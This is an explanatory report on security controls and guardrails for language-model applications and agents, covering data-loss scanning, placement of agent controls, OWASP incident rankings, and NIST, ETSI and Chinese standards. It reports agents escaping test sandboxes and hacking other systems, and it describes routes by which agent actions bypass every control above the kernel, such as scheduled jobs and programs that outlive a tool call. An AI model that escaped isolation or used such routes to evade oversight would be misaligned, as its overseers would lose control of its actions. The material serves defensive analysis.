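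Data can also leak without anyone sending a file. An SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP warns that when several customers share a search system, an attacker may be able to use it to infer things about other customers' documents, even with authentication in place. Keeping each customer's documents in a separate store would remove much of this risk, so the problem is partly a design mistake rather than a limit of access control.

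### Why pattern matching misses a paraphrase

Companies already have data-loss prevention tools, which scan outgoing emails, uploads and messages for confidential data. Traditional tools look mainly for patterns and copies.

Pattern matching works well for data with a strict format. For example, the last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so a scanner can discard about nine in ten random strings of digits. To find text copied from confidential documents, a tool can calculate short codes, called fingerprints, from runs of words in those documents and check whether outgoing text produces the same codes.

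Suppose a confidential plan contains this sentence: "The company will close its Leeds factory in March and move production to Poland." Its 14 words form ten overlapping runs of five words. An exact copy matches all ten. Changing "factory" to "plant" alters the five runs containing it and leaves five matches, which may still be enough to trigger an alert. But "Yorkshire staff lose their jobs this spring, when manufacturing shifts to Poland" matches none of them, and neither does a German translation.

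People could always get a confidential plan past a scanner by rewording it by hand. Language models reword text routinely when they summarise it, so an assistant that summarises the plan for the wrong person can leak it undetected, even when nobody is trying to evade the scanner.

Web application firewalls have a similar weakness. They inspect requests to a website and block those that resemble known attacks, such as database commands in a field meant for a name. A planted instruction can be ordinary prose in any language. Security Arsenal notes that malicious prompts often look like harmless language to traditional firewalls, but its own sample detection rule searches for known jailbreak keywords. The firewall also wouldn't inspect the stranger's message to the email assistant, because the message arrives through the mail server, not as a website request.

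Vendors can fix much of this by adding a language model that classifies text by its meaning and could recognise the factory closure in many wordings and languages. But the product then contains a guard model, with the same false positives, running costs and weakness against adaptive attackers as any other.

Product names can blur the line between guardrails and existing security controls. Akamai, which published *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026), sells a "Firewall for AI" that is a guardrail because it inspects prompts and responses. A10 Networks, which published *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026), lists its AI guardrails separately from its web application firewall. A buyer could describe Akamai's product as an extension of existing security and A10's as dedicated protection, although they do much the same job.

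Even a scanner that interprets the text correctly can't identify a leak without data on who may receive the information. The sentence about Leeds is a leak if the assistant sends it to a journalist, but not if it goes to the company's lawyer.

FIDES labels can handle paraphrase and translation because a summary of a document inherits the document's list of permitted readers, however the model words it. The protection ends when the text leaves the system that tracks the labels, such as when an employee copies the summary into another program.

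### Actions that never reach a control

In their November 2026 guardscope study, Toyoda and colleagues also measured how many of an agent's actions pass through a control. They counted an action as checked if it crossed a point where a control could apply its policy, whether or not the policy's decision was correct. They counted it as bypassed if it took effect without crossing such a point, and as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network block, stopped it.

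The researchers tested Pi and OpenClaw, two programs that run a model and carry out its tool calls. They put controls in different positions, including Microsoft's agent governance toolkit as a gateway between the agent and its tools. In each run, they replayed the same 15 actions without a model. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or accessed credentials. A sensor in the operating system's kernel recorded what happened, so the result didn't depend on the controls' own logs.

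The paper gives no overall share of actions checked, but its counts imply these totals for the designs with the widest coverage.

| Position of the control | Checked | Prevented by a network block | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway that carries all tool calls, with direct network access blocked | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Inside the agent software | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| In the kernel | 7 | 0 | 8 |

No design checked more than 7 of the 15 actions (47%). That share depends on which actions the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how much would be checked for agents in use. A control inside the agent software could check everything an agent does if the agent can act only through tool calls, but it would check a smaller share of what a coding agent does if that agent writes and runs its own scripts. OpenClaw ran with only one gateway design, where its results matched Pi's.

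The controls also missed different actions. Those inside the agent software checked all seven tool calls but none of the eight other actions. The kernel control, a research system called ActPlane, checked seven of those eight but no tool calls. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues didn't run that combination, but they recommend pairing controls at these two levels.

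By contrast, adding a gateway to a control inside the agent software gave the defender more information about some tool calls but covered no new actions. Toyoda and colleagues conclude from their analysis of the designs that five of their 15 routes to the outside world avoid every control above the kernel. In one, the agent asks the operating system to run a job later. In another, a program keeps running after the tool call that started it has finished, so the control may check the original call but not what the program does afterwards. The experiments covered only four of the 15 routes, so the result for most of these five rests on analysis.

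Guardrails in the same positions have the same gaps, but the network block stopped both direct connections without inspecting their content. Isolation is often the next defence against actions that a policy check misses.

### When agents get out of isolation

Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. An argument that relies on isolation therefore has to include the chance that the isolation fails.

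A sandbox is software, so its rules are only as good as the code and settings that enforce them. If a deterministic control has a flaw, it fails the same way every time someone exploits that flaw. Sandboxes face adaptive attacks too, sometimes from the agent inside. Traditional malware can usually try only the escape methods its author gave it, but a capable agent can explore its surroundings and use error messages to decide what to try next.

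Repairs to sandboxes still last better than repairs to filters. Once engineers close an unintended network connection, rewording a prompt won't reopen it, but a guard model retrained on an attack that got through may still miss a reworded version.

The disclosures don't show how often ordinary products would fail, because developers sometimes test agents with fewer safeguards and give them tasks that involve hacking. The risk also depends on what the agent can do inside the sandbox. A coding agent can write programs that probe for weaknesses, while an email assistant with three narrow tools has few ways to look for them. Designers of agents that need to run code should assume that one may eventually escape, and keep passwords and shared services away from any system it could reach first after escaping.

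### What the incident records show

Records of real incidents could help show which of these failures matter most. OWASP (2026) first used them in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, published in August. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement for the ranking.

ReversingLabs, a software security company, interviewed Steve Wilson, who co-founded OWASP's generative AI project. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Its classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of these to sort them by risk. The final ranking gives the practitioners' vote three times the weight of the incident data:

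$$\text{score} = 0.75 \times \text{vote} + 0.25 \times \text{incidents}$$

Prompt injection came first, although it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. To see how the weights allow this, suppose, using invented scores, that prompt injection got 100 in the vote and 5 for incidents, while another risk got 70 for both. Prompt injection would win by about 76 to 70, but with equal weights it would lose by about 53 to 70. OWASP's project leaders chose unequal weights because they didn't want one unusual year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

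Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the low incident count has been explained as a "defense effect", meaning that teams already work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because it depends on how many attacks people attempt, how many succeed and how many successes are reported. If victims report half of the successful attacks, 100,000 attempts with a 0.1% success rate add 50 records to the database, and so do 1,000 attempts with a 10% success rate. The same count could therefore reflect common attacks against good defences or rare attacks against poor ones.

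Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their prompt injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, better detection can't easily explain the low count. The count might be low because permissions are restricted or because attacks go unreported, but the published totals don't separate these explanations.

Under-reporting probably affects some failures more than others. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in software that many organisations use. A company that loses data because it gave its own assistant too much access may have no flaw to register and a strong reason not to disclose the loss. The victim may not notice, since an attack like EchoLeak needs no action from the user. By contrast, members of the public can often see when a chatbot states something false, which may partly explain why misinformation ranks so high in the incident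 data. OWASP also left out 1,075 records, about 14%, because they lacked detail, and those may differ from the rest.

Attacks are also hard to classify because the ten risks overlap, and one attack can involve several of them. Eric describes a diagram in OWASP's document that sorts the risks into ways into a system, weaknesses that make an attack worse, and final effects. In EchoLeak, a planted instruction was the way in and the loss of company data was the effect. An analyst who classified it by its effect would count it as a disclosure of sensitive information, not as prompt injection. Reports of data breaches often describe the loss in more detail than the cause, so the same bias could affect thousands of records.

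Incident counts also depend on what qualifies as an incident. A separate public collection, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, allows several risk labels for one incident. It includes real attacks, newly disclosed flaws, laboratory demonstrations and red-team findings. It also has an entry for each type of test in NVIDIA's garak, a program that scans models for weaknesses. Its count partly reflects what researchers chose to investigate, so the total can change without a change in harm.

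The vote and the incident data agree more closely on excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. It rose from sixth place to third. Both sources are imperfect, but their agreement is better evidence for fixing permissions early than either alone. They disagree most about misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the practitioners' vote and near the top in the incident data. It rose only from ninth to seventh because the vote has so much weight. If the incident data are even roughly right, practitioners underestimate a harm that permissions do little to prevent.

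### Poor configuration, or a poor use for a model

Supporters of existing controls reply that most of these failures come from poor configuration. The agent had more access than it needed, the network rule covered a whole site, or a program could act outside the gateway. OWASP attributes excessive agency to excess functions, permissions and autonomy, which supports their argument. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and authorisation software, told ReversingLabs that "you've turned a breach into a log entry" if a fooled agent can reach only one record and not the whole database.

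This is a good answer for much of the harm from agents' actions described above. Protected backups, separate customer stores and a default block on network traffic would all have prevented or limited specific failures. But configuration mistakes have to count against existing controls, just as missed attacks count against filters. A rule may produce the same result every time, but people still have to choose it, write it correctly and update it when the agent gets a new tool. Almost any leak looks like poor configuration afterwards, so a fair test would measure how often competent teams choose the right permission beforehand.

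Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects that teams can't approve an agent's behaviour in advance when the agent produces it afresh each time. He told ReversingLabs that he would put more effort into detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. That approach suits reversible mistakes, such as a badly sorted inbox, much better than leaked documents or deleted backups, where the first failure may be permanent. Fast detection also relies on logs and monitoring, so it complements the older controls more than it replaces them.

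When configuration can't reduce a risk enough, supporters turn to the National Cyber Security Centre's advice that the task may be a poor use for a language model. The hospital could follow it by giving nurses an ordinary search page for the drug manual that shows the printed dose unchanged. A company whose product is a general chatbot can't drop the language model, so it still has to rely on safety training, a classifier or both to reduce content harm.

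## Who should run the guardrail, and what standards and laws ask for

Either the model's provider or the company that deploys a general chatbot can run the classifier that protects it. The provider can read the model's activations and notice when the same attack technique turns up among many customers. The deployer knows who the users are, what the chatbot is for and which answers would break the company's rules.

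### Whether a plain chatbot needs its own filter

Schulhoff argues that a company gains nothing by putting a guardrail on a chatbot that has no tools and no access to private data. "Only labs can prevent harmful information generation from the models they build," he writes. A user who wants hate speech or weapons instructions can get them from the same model elsewhere, either by downloading it if it is open or, if it is closed, by going to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or paying for direct access.

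Schulhoff is mostly right about weapons. Suppose 100 people try to get dangerous instructions from a retailer's chatbot and the retailer's filter stops 95 of them. If 90 of those 95 then get the instructions from another service, the filter has kept only five people from getting them. The model provider's filter can do more, because it covers every application that reaches the model through the provider's servers. The provider can also use the model's activations and pay experts to attack the system, so its weapons classifier will probably be better than anything the retailer could build.

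Schulhoff's argument is much weaker when the harm depends on where the answer appears. A screenshot of an abusive reply under the retailer's logo embarrasses the retailer even if any other chatbot would have written the same thing. *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, tells companies that build chatbots on someone else's model to assess the reputational and legal risks of misleading or inappropriate content. A filter won't stop a determined prankster, but it can stop many casual attempts and some replies that nobody was trying to provoke. Schulhoff agrees that such output looks bad, but he goes too far in saying the company can't do anything about it.

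Children are another exception. A child who receives sexual content from a homework app may not have been looking for it, so it doesn't matter that the same text is available elsewhere. The provider of a general model may not know that the app's users are children.

For regulated advice, the opposite of Schulhoff's claim is true. If a customer asks a bank's chatbot which shares to buy, a direct answer might be fine from a general assistant but break the rules the bank operates under. The provider has no reason to block the answer for everyone, so the bank has to block it in its own chatbot. Schulhoff accepts that a ban on discussing competitors may be useful. Rules about share tips, drug doses or young users are just as specific, so his concession applies to them too, although he doesn't seem to realise it.

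Filtering for these purposes is also easier. Most people who ask a bank for share tips aren't attackers and won't spend hours rewording the question, so a filter that misses 5% of such requests still removes nearly all of the problem. Over-blocking is the bigger worry, since some untuned guard models have flagged more than a third of legitimate legal questions. A bank would need to test its filter on its own customers' questions before switching it on.

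| Harm | Who should run the filter | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons instructions | The provider | Its filter covers many applications, and it can use activations |
| Share tips from a bank's chatbot | The deployer | The rule applies to the bank, not to the model |
| Sexual content in a children's app | The deployer, in addition to the provider | The deployer knows the users' ages |
| Planted instructions in email | Both | The provider can train the model to resist, but only the deployer can restrict the tools |

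Schulhoff would agree that the last case is dangerous, because he limits his argument to chatbots that can't act. He reports that most of the prompt injection vulnerabilities he sees come from poor security practice, such as code running outside a sandbox or badly set data permissions. A provider can't fix those problems for its customers.

### Open-weight models

The provider of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, so anyone can run it on their own computers. The provider can also publish a guard model, as Meta does with Llama Guard, but can't make anyone use it. Nor can the provider use any safeguard that depends on running the service, such as banning accounts, watching for new attacks or adding a classifier after launch, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.

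To prevent prohibited uses, ETSI's guide advises a company that sells access to its model to train safety measures into the model, put guardrails on the service and monitor activity. For a small organisation that releases its model openly, it recommends training in the safety measures and watermarking the output, which means adding a hidden pattern that identifies text as the model's. Neither measure needs a separate filter, but someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so a determined criminal can run an open model with no guardrail.

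An honest company deploying the model can still add a guardrail, and has more reason to, because the model comes without a provider's filter. Schulhoff's argument still applies to malicious users of a plain chatbot, but only the model's trained refusals protect ordinary users until the company adds something else. But the company can read the model's activations, so it could train a probe like Anthropic's.

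ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) notes that an organisation that modifies an AI system it deploys may count as a provider under the EU's AI Act.

### NIST's overlays

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use. In 2025 it began writing control overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) quotes NIST's concept paper as saying that AI brings risks "distinct from traditional software", but that organisations can adapt "familiar SP 800-53 controls" to meet them. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* adds the practical reason that many organisations already apply these controls and have procedures for assessing them.

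NIST (2026) set out the method in a draft outline for predictive AI, the kind that forecasts machine failures or scores job applicants:

1. Assume that the organisation already applies the catalogue's standard set of controls for systems of moderate impact.
2. Take NIST's list of known attacks on AI and match each attack to the controls that would counter it.
3. Mark which of those controls the standard set already includes.
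4. Tailor each control by filling in its blanks, changing its wording or adding guidance.

The vulnerability scanning control, for example, has a blank for how often to scan. The outline fills it in with "at system deployment", after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk.

Least privilege (AC-06 in the catalogue) is already in the standard set. The overlay doesn't change the requirement but adds guidance on applying it. The guidance extends least privilege to services and AI agents as well as people, suggests separate identities for the systems that train, run and monitor a model, and limits each service account to particular datasets and computers. The email assistant with its own identity and narrow credentials would fit this guidance well.

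Input validation (SI-10) and output filtering (SI-15) come closer to guardrails, but the outline only lists them as candidates, without guidance. In the catalogue, SI-10 is a check that inputs are valid, and SI-15 is a check that a program's output matches the expected content, but a chatbot's reply has no expected content to match. An overlay for generative AI could apply SI-15 to tool calls and call for a guard model to check free text, which would make the guard model a way of meeting an existing control. If the overlay didn't specify how to check free text, a company could claim to meet SI-15 with a short list of banned phrases.

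The outline advises organisations to check incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This advice may work for sensor readings but would need rewriting for language models, since it relies on the comparison with SQL injection that David C warned against. One of the outline's two example systems screens CVs, and David C's example of prompt injection was a line hidden in a CV.

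NIST plans an overview and four overlays, covering predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. The work is running late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but the January outline moved the drafts of the overview and the predictive overlay to the end of June 2026. The other drafts were to follow during 2026 and 2027, with all final versions due in 2027. When NIST updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on October 20, 2026, it listed no generative volume, and its only overlay text was the January outline.

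The page's title follows an executive order of September 29, 2026, which directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The project was previously called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. The new abbreviation could cause confusion because the catalogue already uses SI for "System and Information Integrity", the control family that includes SI-10 and SI-15.

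The overlays will be optional even when complete, and they will not cover much of the harm that content can cause. NIST says they focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison may threaten none of these in the usual sense. The volume for developers will come closest to covering such harm, since NIST plans to draw on its draft guidance about misuse of powerful models.

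### Requiring a filter, an outcome or a process

A rule-maker can require a company to install a filter, reach a measured level of safety, or follow a process such as testing and keeping records. ETSI, China and the EU combine these requirements differently.

ETSI's baseline is mainly about process. It requires companies to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs, test the system before release, and log what users and the system do. The only provision that mentions guardrails is a recommendation that developers describe them in their documentation, so a company with no guardrail could still meet the standard. Its one broad requirement about outcomes is that systems withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, but it sets no success rate. A company might meet that requirement with a guard model or by relying on permissions.

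The baseline is clearer about who does what. It requires developers to tell the organisations that deploy their systems about any security threat they can't resolve, and those organisations to warn their users. A provider that can't fully prevent prompt injection would therefore have to say so. The deployer must also run its own tests before launch, with the developer's support.

European standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt ETSI's baseline standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption doesn't make it law, and Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists no underlying directive or regulation. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds partly on a UK government code of practice.

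China does require filters. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in effect since November 1, 2025, covers generative AI services offered to the public. Companies must check what users type with keywords, classifiers and other means, and must suspend service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. If the model runs on a phone or another device, a security module must check its output against keyword lists, which the company updates when the device is online. This is one way to ship a filter with a model, but it can't bind someone who downloads open weights and runs them independently.

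The Chinese standard also requires certain test results. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The test uses the model's original output, before any other processing, so a company can't pass by putting an output filter on an unsafe model. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit, which has no equivalent in ETSI's baseline, is a good idea because without it a company could pass by refusing nearly everything.

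The 31 risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and, first on the list, incitement to subvert state power. The same filters therefore serve both political censorship and user safety. Services for minors must let guardians set limits such as maximum usage time, and services that give medical, psychological or financial information need protection that matches the risk. Whoever offers the service to the public has these duties, which supports the case for deployers having their own safeguards.

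The Standardization Administration of China lists the standard as recommended, not mandatory. It probably carries more weight than that label suggests, because it supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion. The English translation comes with a note expressing doubt about how far the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

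In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that providers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, so it does not cover a bank that only deploys a chatbot. The chapter's examples of safeguards include filtering inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse, and limiting who has access. Signatories can choose among these, but they must assess the risks and write down how they will manage them.

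| Instrument | Separate filter | Measured outcome | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's overlays | Undecided for generative AI | None so far | Optional |
| ETSI's baseline | Not required | Must withstand attacks, with no set rate | Voluntary European standard |
| China's standard | Required for users' input, and for output on devices | 90% safe answers, and limits on refusals | Recommended, but used in registration |
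| EU code of practice | One option among several | No set rate | Voluntary, linked to the AI Act |

None of the four gives a deployer a good reason to rely on a filter alone. China's standard, which has the strongest filter requirement, also calls for testing the model without the filter.

### Guardrails inside firewalls and cloud platforms

A company that wants a guardrail may already own a product that includes one. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a market directory, listed 17 tools in November 2026. Cloudflare sells prompt injection detection as a paid add-on for its web application firewall. Fortinet announced in October that customers of its network firewalls could get its AI guardrails as a cloud service. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer guardrails on their cloud platforms.

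Larger companies have also bought several of the specialists. F5, which sells networking and security products, bought CalypsoAI and renamed its product F5 AI Guardrails. Lakera Guard is now Check Point AI Guardrails, and Prompt Security belongs to SentinelOne. The same classifier could therefore have changed from a separate product to a firewall feature from one year to the next.

That change can affect who manages the guardrail. If it is a setting on the firewall, the network team will probably manage it, and may not know which financial questions the bank's chatbot mustn't answer. Someone who does know has to write the policy and review the false alarms. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) says that a company that builds an AI application is "responsible and accountable" for implementing controls in it. The company would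 still have that responsibility if it bought the guardrail from a firewall vendor.

Free tools carry a different risk, which is that their developers may stop updating them. The directory lists five tools that are open source or have an open-source edition. The developers of one, LLM Guard, stopped maintaining it in July 2026, and the code of another, Vigil, hasn't changed since January 2024. A deployer who keeps using either one has to keep up with new attacks without the developers' help. The directory had not yet published laboratory results for any of its 17 tools, so it doesn't show how well they work.

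### What an auditor can check

An auditor can check most of a deterministic rule directly. If a rule bars an assistant from sending email outside the company, the auditor can read the setting, send a test message to an outside address and look through the change log. The test will give the same result tomorrow unless somebody changes the rule or the software around it. The auditor still has to look for other ways the assistant could send information outside, such as calendar invitations or network connections opened by the agent's own code. These checks don't show whether the rule is the right one, which depends on what the company wants the assistant to do.

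An auditor can just as easily confirm which version of a classifier is running, what score triggers a block, and whether all traffic passes through it. A check like this could have caught Anthropic's inactive filters on contractor chats long before 11 months had passed.

The classifier's performance is harder to establish, because the auditor can only estimate it from a sample. In the Chinese standard's test of the model, for example, an assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and the model passes if at least 90% of its answers are safe. With 1,000 questions, a model whose true rate is 89% would still pass about one time in six, assuming that the questions are a random sample and the answers are independent. A larger sample would make this less likely.

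A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If a classifier catches all 1,000 attacks in a random sample, an auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 0.3% of attacks of that kind. The calculation is

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$$

where $p$ is the highest miss rate that would still give a perfect score 5% of the time. Solving it gives a $p$ of about 0.003. The result applies only to attacks from the same source as the sample, so the auditor would also need adaptive tests of the running system.

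The Chinese standard sets no pass rate for the filter on users' input. The Standardization Administration of China tells assessors to look for a detection mechanism in the company's technical documents and to check that the company has published its rules for suspending users. A company with a poor classifier could pass both checks. Assessors therefore measure the model more carefully than the guardrail the standard requires.

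Audit results also go out of date. China's standard requires companies to have a procedure for reassessing a model after an important update, and ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version that needs new security tests. When the vendor of a guardrail service updates its classifier, the version that passed the audit is no longer in use, so the deployer should keep the test questions and run them again.
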